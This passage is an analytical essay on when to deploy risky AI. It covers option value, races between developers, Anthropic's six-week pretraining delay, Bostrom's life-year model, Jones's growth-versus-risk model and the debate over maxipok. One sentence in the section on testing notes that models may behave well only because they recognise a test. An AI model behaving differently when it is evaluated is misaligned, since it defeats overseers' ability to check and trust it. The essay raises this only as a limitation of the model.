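The same calculation works for a long shot. Suppose a plan has a 17% chance of success if its method is sound and a 1% chance otherwise. If there is a 25% chance that the method is sound, the plan's overall chance of success, q, is 5%. If s is 4%, the rule q > s favours deploying now.

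Suppose a year's research would reveal whether the method is sound. People could then deploy only a sound plan and otherwise take the 4% default. Leaving aside the danger of the extra year, their chance would be 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 4%, or 7.25%. Deploying now gives them 5%, one percentage point more than never deploying, so the option value of waiting for the research is 2.25 points.

The danger of the extra year affects only the cases in which people later deploy, because s already includes the chance of doom during that year. If doom is equally likely whether or not the method is sound, waiting is worth 4.25% × (1 − h) + 3%. This exceeds 5% as long as h is below about 53%, even though nobody has improved the plan.

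This advantage disappears if s is very close to zero. Suppose s is 0.5% and the research shows the method is unsound. The plan then has a 1% chance of success, which is still better than the default, so people would deploy it anyway. A pessimist may be right that a particular test isn't worth waiting for, since no result would change the decision.

But research can also help people choose between plans. Suppose one plan has a 9% chance of working and another has a 1% chance, and nobody yet knows which is which. Choosing at random gives a 5% chance. Finding out first gives 9%, so a year's research is worthwhile unless the chance of doom during that year is above 44%, even when s is zero.

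### When waiting has no such value

If a year's delay would produce no useful information and no improvement in safety, nothing compensates for its danger. People who would deploy next year anyway should then deploy now. As Fisher points out, the freedom to postpone has value only because people expect to learn something by waiting.

Waiting may never provide some kinds of information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development as time passed, whether or not they had started it. That is only partly true of AI, since the most important evidence about a system's behaviour comes after deployment. Anyone who waited for that evidence before deciding whether to deploy would wait forever.

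A limited trial can sometimes provide information that waiting does not, while leaving the option to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI, and in its model a firm can pay for a small pilot, learn from it, and still abandon the project. Similarly, if a plan's failures are almost always harmless, people can usually try something else after it fails. An all-or-nothing plan rules out another attempt whether it succeeds or fails.

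The same paper cautions that a decision made in stages is an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later and its possible losses in the meantime are limited. AI developers may meet neither condition. Waiting itself carries a chance of extinction, and developers may lose the opportunity to deploy if a government seizes the system, the people able to run it leave, or a rival acts first.

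Suppose nothing causes doom during the year, but the opportunity may disappear and leave humanity with its default chance, s. If s is 1% and the plan's chance will rise from 5% to 8%, waiting is better if the probability of losing the opportunity is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the opportunity is certain to disappear, waiting leaves only the default chance, so the rule q > s applies again.

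## Default estimates that depend on what rivals do

A developer that holds back does not stop anyone else from deploying, so its estimate of s is partly a forecast of how other people will behave. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of survival if every rival also holds back, and a 1% chance if any of them deploys. The developer's own plan offers 5% either way, because it would take effect before the rivals could act. Let x be the chance that all of them hold back. With all chances in percent:

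1. Waiting gives s = 30x + 1 × (1 − x), which simplifies to 1 + 29x.
2. Deploying is better when 5 > 1 + 29x.
3. Rearranging gives x < 4/29, or **13.8%**.

If the developer puts x at 10%, s is 3.9%, and 3 of those 3.9 percentage points come from the possibility that everyone holds back. So a developer who understood alignment perfectly could still get s badly wrong by misjudging whether another company's board will hold back.

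The break-even value of x depends on how much restraint would achieve. If humanity had an 80% chance when everyone held back, the break-even value would fall to 5.1%. If the chance were only 10% because a halt merely postponed the danger, the break-even value would rise to 44%. The number of rivals also matters. If the five rivals in Yudkowsky's forecast decided independently, each would need a 67% chance of holding back for x to reach 13.8%. But they probably wouldn't decide independently, since a treaty could restrain all five at once, and a rumour that one was about to deploy could alarm the other four.

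### How a low estimate can make itself true

Suppose two developers, A and B, reason this way about each other. Each gives its own plan a 5% chance of working and the other's 1%, and each expects to act first if both deploy. Each cell of the table gives A's estimate of humanity's chance of survival, followed by B's.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 30%, 30% | 1%, 5% |
| **A deploys** | 5%, 1% | 5%, 5% |

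A should wait if it expects B to wait, because 30% is better than 5%, and deploy if it expects B to deploy, because 5% is better than 1%. The same is true for B. If both put x at 10%, both deploy, and each sees the other deploy as it had predicted. With the same technology, if both had put x at 50%, each would have estimated s at 15.5%, both would have waited, and humanity would have had a 30% chance.

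Each developer prefers to wait if the other does, which makes this what game theorists call a coordination game. Reassuring each that the other will wait may be enough to keep both from deploying. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would deploy even if it were certain that the other would wait.

The two developers in the table also disagree. If A deploys alone, A puts humanity's chance of survival at 5% and B puts it at 1%, so at least one is wrong. If they agreed that either plan had a 5% chance, A would gain nothing by acting before B, and waiting would never be the worse choice. So developers who care only about survival will race only if they think their own AI is safer than their rivals'. People tend to overestimate their own plans, which is a reason to distrust that belief when every developer holds it. Both developers are also too confident that they will act first. If each has an even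 chance of acting first, the bottom right cell falls to 3% and the break-even value of x falls to 7.4%.

People who are far from certain of doom can reason the same way. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) considers a company that expects things to go well with about 80% probability if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. The commenter says that stopping alone is then a bad bet. Even if joint restraint made survival certain, the company should wait only if x is above 50%, so it needs much more assurance about its rivals than the pessimist in the first example.

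### Tan's race model

So far the developers have wanted only survival. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a prize for winning. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy (the leader) pays a cost I. With probability p the AI is aligned and the leader gains a prize V, of which the other rival (the follower) gets no share in the simplest version. Otherwise both rivals suffer a loss D.

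1. The leader's expected payoff is pV − (1 − p)D − I.
2. The follower's expected payoff is −(1 − p)D.
3. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels. Leading is better than following when pV > I, or **V > I/p**.

The size of the catastrophe no longer affects the decision. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only when V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/p. When V lies between these two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each rival expects deployment to harm it more than help it, but deploys anyway because following would be worse. Someone acting for both rivals would count the loss twice and so set an even higher threshold. In the table, p is 50% and I is 1.

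| Loss to each rival (D) | Prize that triggers deployment | Prize that makes it worthwhile for the leader | Prize that makes it worthwhile for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 2,002 |

Tan assumes that p rises as researchers spend more time on safety. A developer with no rivals would therefore have good reason to wait, as in the earlier examples of option value. A rival removes most of that reason, because a developer that waits may lose the prize and still suffer the catastrophe. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it has more reason to hold back the more destructive a war would be.

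The cancellation depends on somebody deploying. Tan compares leading with following, and leaves out the case in which both hold back. If the rival holds back with probability x, which is zero in Tan's result, and both holding back has a value of zero, waiting has an expected cost of (1 − x)(1 − p)D. The prize that triggers deployment becomes (I + x(1 − p)D)/p. In the last row of the table, it rises from 2 to 12 if x is 1%, and to 102 if x is 10%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters deployment if there is some chance that the rival will hold back.

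Tan defends that assumption by distinguishing his model from one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND in 2025. In that model, two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. If the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first, mutual restraint becomes stable, and the game has the same form as the one between A and B. Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That fits 2026 better, but an x of exactly zero is still a strong assumption, especially for short delays.

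Tan also considers rivals who each believe that their own AI is more likely to be aligned. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium":

D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance of alignment).

With this premium, a larger D makes each rival deploy sooner. The game between A and B has no prize, so they race only because of the four-point difference between 5% and 1%. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic aims to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one, and describes its strategy as setting an example that competitors will want to copy.

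Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes two ways to change them:

- *Liability.* A developer would post a large deposit and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm followed. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be 2D. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.
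- *Prize-sharing.* The winner would have to give the loser part of the gains. In the row of the table where D is 100, the loser's share would need to be 49.5%.

He also recommends verification. Monitoring reassures both rivals while neither is close to deployment. Near the end, it could show the slower one that it is about to lose and provoke it into deploying something unsafe, so he would combine monitoring with prize-sharing. Tan expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, unless it leads governments to adopt such measures. If each rival trusts its own AI more, the fright could speed up the race.

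Prize-sharing would do little to restrain a developer that wants only survival, because it doesn't care about the prize. To wait, it would need evidence that its rivals will hold back, or that its own AI is no safer than theirs.

### What one company's delay buys

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

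The next day, the AI Futures Project published a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI research, estimating how fast AI software improves from the computing power and labour that go into it. In the simulation, better AI speeds up further research, first by automating coding and later "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions and report the median. They can estimate a policy's effect by comparing runs with and without it.

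The delay has so little effect in the model mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods through other research and use them when pretraining starts. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same problem with an industry-wide limit on pretraining. Unused improvements build up, and a company can catch up quickly once the limit ends.

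Measures that slow research on making AI more capable have larger estimated effects. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for this research, and proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on this research.

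| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
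| 15% cap on computing power, from January 2027 | Runaway AI self-improvement | About a year |

Gould and Bostock produced the two figures for superintelligence, and Larsen and Dean the one for the cap. The others are Lifland's.

These figures are rough. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of the model's settings and the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, but by November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought AI would probably automate all of AI research, a later milestone, in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). An error in the date may matter less for the estimated delay, because it affects the runs with and without the policy alike. Even if the direct postponement is several times longer than the estimated two to three days, it is still much shorter than six weeks.

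But the figure measures only postponement. It excludes the benefit of the work Anthropic's staff do in that time, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If six weeks of work make the next model harder to steal or more likely to be aligned, the company has improved humanity's odds even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit.

It is also unclear how other companies will respond to the six-week delay. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Other companies might copy the delay, which would add more time, or they might use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front also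 induces others to race toward superintelligence. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to imitate or steal.

The effect on law could be larger than all of these. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the principles it wants Congress to adopt. Suppose the announcement adds just one percentage point to the chance of a law that would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. That adds an average of 3.7 days, more than the direct effect of the delay. If legislators instead conclude that companies can regulate themselves, the announcement could bring runaway self-improvement sooner.

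A delay could also raise rivals' estimates of x, but only if they believe the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a sham after such a public statement. Outsiders can't easily check whether a delay is real, which is a practical argument for the verification Tan recommends.

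In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer waits without guarantees from competitors. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it. In the game between A and B, a developer that follows this advice lowers the chance of survival by four percentage points if the other deploys, but only if it is right that its own plan is safer. If the two plans are equally dangerous, stopping does not lower the chance of survival and might persuade the other developer to stop. Amodei does not accept that Anthropic is on track to destroy the world, and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

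Lifland proposes that the United States find out what its rivals will do. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

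## Counting years of life instead of survival

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and those who die during a long slowdown gain nothing if humanity survives afterwards. Counting only survival ignores this loss, so Bostrom counts years of life instead in his working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, doom is nearly certain even without AI, because everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades.

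Bostrom's first calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once.

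1. Never launching gives each person 40 years.
2. Launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
3. Launching is better when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so the chance of success must be above 2.9%.
4. The risk x must therefore be below **97.1%**.

A plan with a 4% chance of success passes this test, and one with a 1% chance fails it. The greatest acceptable risk depends on how many years success would add and how good they would be. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%, or 67% if those years were twice as good as present ones.

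### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. Each year of research reduces the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion, but a person who waits a year has about a 2.5% chance of dying first. The trade-off is the same as in Binder's model, with ordinary death as the background hazard.

If a launch has a 50% risk of failure and research cuts that risk by 1% a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%. That proportional gain of 1% is too small to make up for the 2.5% chance of dying while waiting, so people should launch at once. If research instead cuts the risk by 10% a year, the chance of success rises to 55%, and waiting is better.

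As the risk falls, another year of research achieves less, until the gain only just matches the danger of dying. Solving Bostrom's equations for the risk at that point gives

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + γ),

where m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400), and γ is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The second column of the table comes from this formula, and the waits are Bostrom's.

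| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

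(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the misprint.)

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an earlier launch. When progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they reach it within a year or two. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits. For a long shot with a 95% risk, even progress of 1% a year justifies waiting three decades.

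### Discounting, diminishing returns and tests

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in stages. Each row of the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 50% risk, cut by 1% a year | 50% risk, cut by 10% a year | 95% risk, cut by 1% a year | 95% risk, cut by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No wait | 9.4 years | 31.4 years | 15.5 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 92.9 years | 17.4 years |
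| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 44.2 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra life has diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 46.3 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If safety never improves, the greatest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. Doubling the quality of life after success raises it to about 72%.

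The last row accounts for most people's unwillingness to accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which makes 35 times as much life only about 14 times as valuable. This favors more caution, but it usually changes the best waiting time by only a year or two.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario AGI is available now, and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If it starts at 95%, the best pause is 6.3 years. When AGI is ten years away and people can speed up its arrival, it can be best to build it immediately and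 then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy depends on the early burst of progress, which he argues for without data.

In another version, the developer doesn't know how risky the system is and tests it each time research cuts the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better with tests in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%, because the developer can launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones. But Bostrom's model doesn't include systems that behave well only because they recognise a test.

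A medical breakthrough would justify much longer pauses. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI was available, the 6.3-year pause would become 24.7 years, or 41.2 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would justify waiting longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

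### When doom is ten years away

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon has a different default. Suppose doom is due in exactly ten years, humanity has a 1% chance of escaping it (s = 1%), and nobody dies of anything else in the meantime. An all-or-nothing plan carried out today succeeds with probability q and otherwise kills everyone immediately. Let L be the number of years each person can expect to live once the danger is over.

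1. Deploying gives each person q × L years on average.
2. Waiting gives everyone ten years and then a 1% chance of L more, which is 10 + 0.01 × L.
3. Deploying is better when **q > 0.01 + 10/L**.

If success brings 1,400 years, q must be above about 1.7%, and if it brings only 40, q must be above 26%. Under the survival rule, q > s, anything above 1% would be enough in both cases. Each threshold is higher than 1% by the time left before doom divided by L, as the next table shows.

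| Years until doom | Break-even q if L is 40 years | If L is 100 years | If L is 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 76% | 31% | 3.1% |

A plan with a 5% chance of success makes survival five times as likely as waiting does. But if L is 40, the plan gives people an average of 2 years and waiting gives them 10.4, because under the plan most of them would lose their last decade and get nothing in return. If L is 1,400, the plan gives an average of 70 years and waiting gives 24.

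The case for deploying depends on people living very long after success and caring about the distant centuries of their lives as much as about next year. With a 3% discount rate, the ten years before doom are worth about 8.6, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33. This puts the break-even q at about 27%, slightly higher than for a 40-year life without discounting.

Ordinary deaths would lower the 1.7% figure only to about 1.4%, but they matter more if the plan will still be available later. If nobody died of ordinary causes, people should wait until just before doom is due to carry out the plan, because everyone would gain almost ten years and lose nothing. At Bostrom's death rate, about 22% of people would die during those ten years. A plan with a 5% chance of bringing 1,400 years is then worth 70 years if people use it today and about 63 if they use it at the last moment,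 so the reason to hurry in this example is ordinary deaths rather than the approach of doom.

### Future generations and the 97% threshold

Bostrom had planned to include in his paper an analysis of which launch date gives humanity the best chance of survival, but he set it aside for future work that he says "might never get done". He also says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

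In the comments on the paper, Habryka objected that the person-affecting view largely determines the answer in advance. If earlier generations had followed it, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible position, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction.

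Even a little concern for later generations changes the results substantially. One commenter asked how much longer people would wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to launch in eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which by Bostrom's formula would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If doom is nearly certain anyway, however, concern for later generations favours whichever option gives humanity the better chance, which may not be waiting.

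Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter inferred that the simple model would accept killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, which most people would find horrifying. The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody, while the 3% could at least have descendants.

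Bostrom replied that the 97% figure indicates only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies explain why someone might accept one deal and reject the other, but they rely on moral considerations that the life-year calculation omits. The calculation therefore cannot justify a launch by itself.

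### What people want, and who decides

Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He did not address the wish that the world not end, leaving it for the analysis he had postponed. This is a large omission, because that wish may conflict most with a risky launch.

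Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Another commenter questioned whether everyone would get the longer life. If only about 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would hardly rise.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes similar complaints about future generations and people's real preferences, and adds one about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and he told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but a favourable average outcome would not entitle a company to impose the gamble on people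 who had refused it.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which he can defend the modest claim that the paper only explores one moral view when challenged, while readers take away the bolder claim that the world should hurry. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in support of the bolder claim, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström points out that Bostrom's results include an immediate launch at a 95% risk. That result holds only if safety research achieves nothing, and it disappears once people discount the future by 3% a year.

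### Wealth, longer lives and the curvature of utility

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and people choose how long to run it.

Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. At a risk of 1% a year, running the AI for another year brings an expected loss of 1% × v and a gain of 10%, so people should continue until v reaches 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If the risk were 2% a year, people should never switch the AI on, because v is already above the new stopping point of 5.

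How fast v rises depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- With a curvature of 1, v = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33%.
- With a curvature of 2, v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%.
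- With a curvature of 3, the total risk worth taking is 2%.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. In his second model, he instead calculates the greatest one-off risk worth taking to have AI, rather than do without it and have growth of 2% a year.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
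| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When the curvature is above 1, consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a limit. With a curvature of 2 or 3, that limit is not far above the value of a year of an average American's life today, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. The value of living longer has no such limit. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy, and at these curvatures it raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Bostrom's very high thresholds likewise come mostly from the extra centuries of life.

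If people discount the future less and the curvature is 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because they have a larger future to lose. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because Jones also counts the longer lives of future generations. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

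Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post about Jones's paper, adds economic growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. People then have less reason to gamble on the AI, because they will grow richer without it. With a curvature close to 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause helps only when the curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in other cases it lowers that value because it delays the growth.

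When Houlden first let people choose the length of the pause, the best choice was often no pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly picked the best option among pauses of similar length instead of the best overall. The corrected code produces non-zero pauses that the original table missed. Houlden left that table in the post, but it is not reliable evidence that pausing is seldom worthwhile.

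## Survival probability, expected value and log odds

The rule q > s compares chances of survival and ignores how good the surviving futures are. To bring that in, let V₁ be the average value of the futures in which humanity survives after carrying out the plan, and V₀ the average value of those in which it survives without the plan. If doom is worth 0, deploying is worth qV₁ and waiting is worth sV₀. Deploying therefore has the higher expected value when

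**q/s > V₀/V₁**.

If every surviving future is equally good, the value of survival cancels, so the right-hand side is 1 and the condition is again q > s. If all failures are also equally bad, maximising the chance of survival and maximising expected value always lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when some surviving futures are better than others or some failures are worse than others.

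### Bostrom's maxipok rule

The best-known argument for looking only at the chance of survival comes from *Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which is much older than Bostrom's paper on years of life. Bostrom pointed out that an advanced civilisation could support a very large number of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay means an enormous number of lives are never lived. But he concluded that standard utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, and maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space.

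Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defends the maxipok rule, which he first stated in 2002: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He argues for the rule from the number of people who could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could still be lived. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives.

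Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the principle of choosing the option with the best worst case. People can never rule out extinction entirely, so he thinks maximin implies everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow. Maximin would favour waiting over a long shot whenever failure would kill people sooner than the default would, even if q were 99%.

His definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction, permanent stagnation below technological maturity, reaching maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, and reaching it but later ruining humanity's prospects. In the earlier treaty example, a halt with a 10% chance of coming about and lasting raised s to about 11%. If the halt permanently kept humanity from technological maturity, it would count as stagnation, and s would be only 0.9%. A plan with a 4% chance of an OK outcome would then be better than waiting. A halt that people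 lifted after solving alignment would still be OK, so a treaty's value under maxipok depends on whether and how the halt would end.

### Futures of unequal value

Suppose deploying an AI doubles the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, but leads to a future worth only 30% as much as the one humanity might reach by waiting. Under maxipok, deploying is the better choice, provided that the poorer future still counts as OK. But waiting has the higher expected value. If the better future is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is 0.01 and that of deploying is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. To break even, the future reached by deploying would have to be worth half as much as the better one.

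An AI able to stop every other developer would give great power to whoever controlled it, and they might never give it up. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of maxipok co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the arrival of AGI as a likely moment of lock-in, when a particular set of values or distribution of power becomes permanent. But a future with an aligned superintelligence may also be far better than one in which humanity survives by giving up advanced AI, which could favour the plan.

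The critique gives an example in which maxipok does harm. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would be more authoritarian and permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, although it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

The next table shows how good the plan's future must be, compared with the default future, for deploying to break even. The last row covers the world government.

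| Waiting (s) | Plan (q) | Lowest acceptable value of the plan's future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 25% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 51% | 98% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% |

A one-point gain in survival can make up for the loss of half the future's value when s is 1%, but for only a hundredth of it when s is 99%. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that explains why. With the symbols above, the plan's total effect on expected value is

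(q − s)V₀ + q(V₁ − V₀).

The first term, the existential impact, comes from changing the chance of survival, and the second, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good survival is. The terms are +0.01 and −0.05 for the world government, and +0.01 and −0.014 for the plan that doubles the chance of survival to 2%.

The trajectory impact is multiplied by the survival probability, q, so it shrinks as q falls. Making every surviving future 10% better adds 0.08 to expected value if the chance of survival is 80%, but only 0.001 if it is 1%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 in both cases. A pessimist therefore has more reason than an optimist to concentrate on survival, and the critique of maxipok is weakest for the people most likely to favour a long shot.

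### The dispute over maxipok

Beckstead (2013) made an early version of the objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but argued that many actions besides reducing existential risk may affect it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that maxipok is reliable only if a claim it calls Dichotomy is true. According to Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, and nothing people do can lead to one in between. The paper considers several reasons for believing this and rejects them.

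One view is that decent societies keep improving until they are nearly ideal, so any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90%. The critique's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it.

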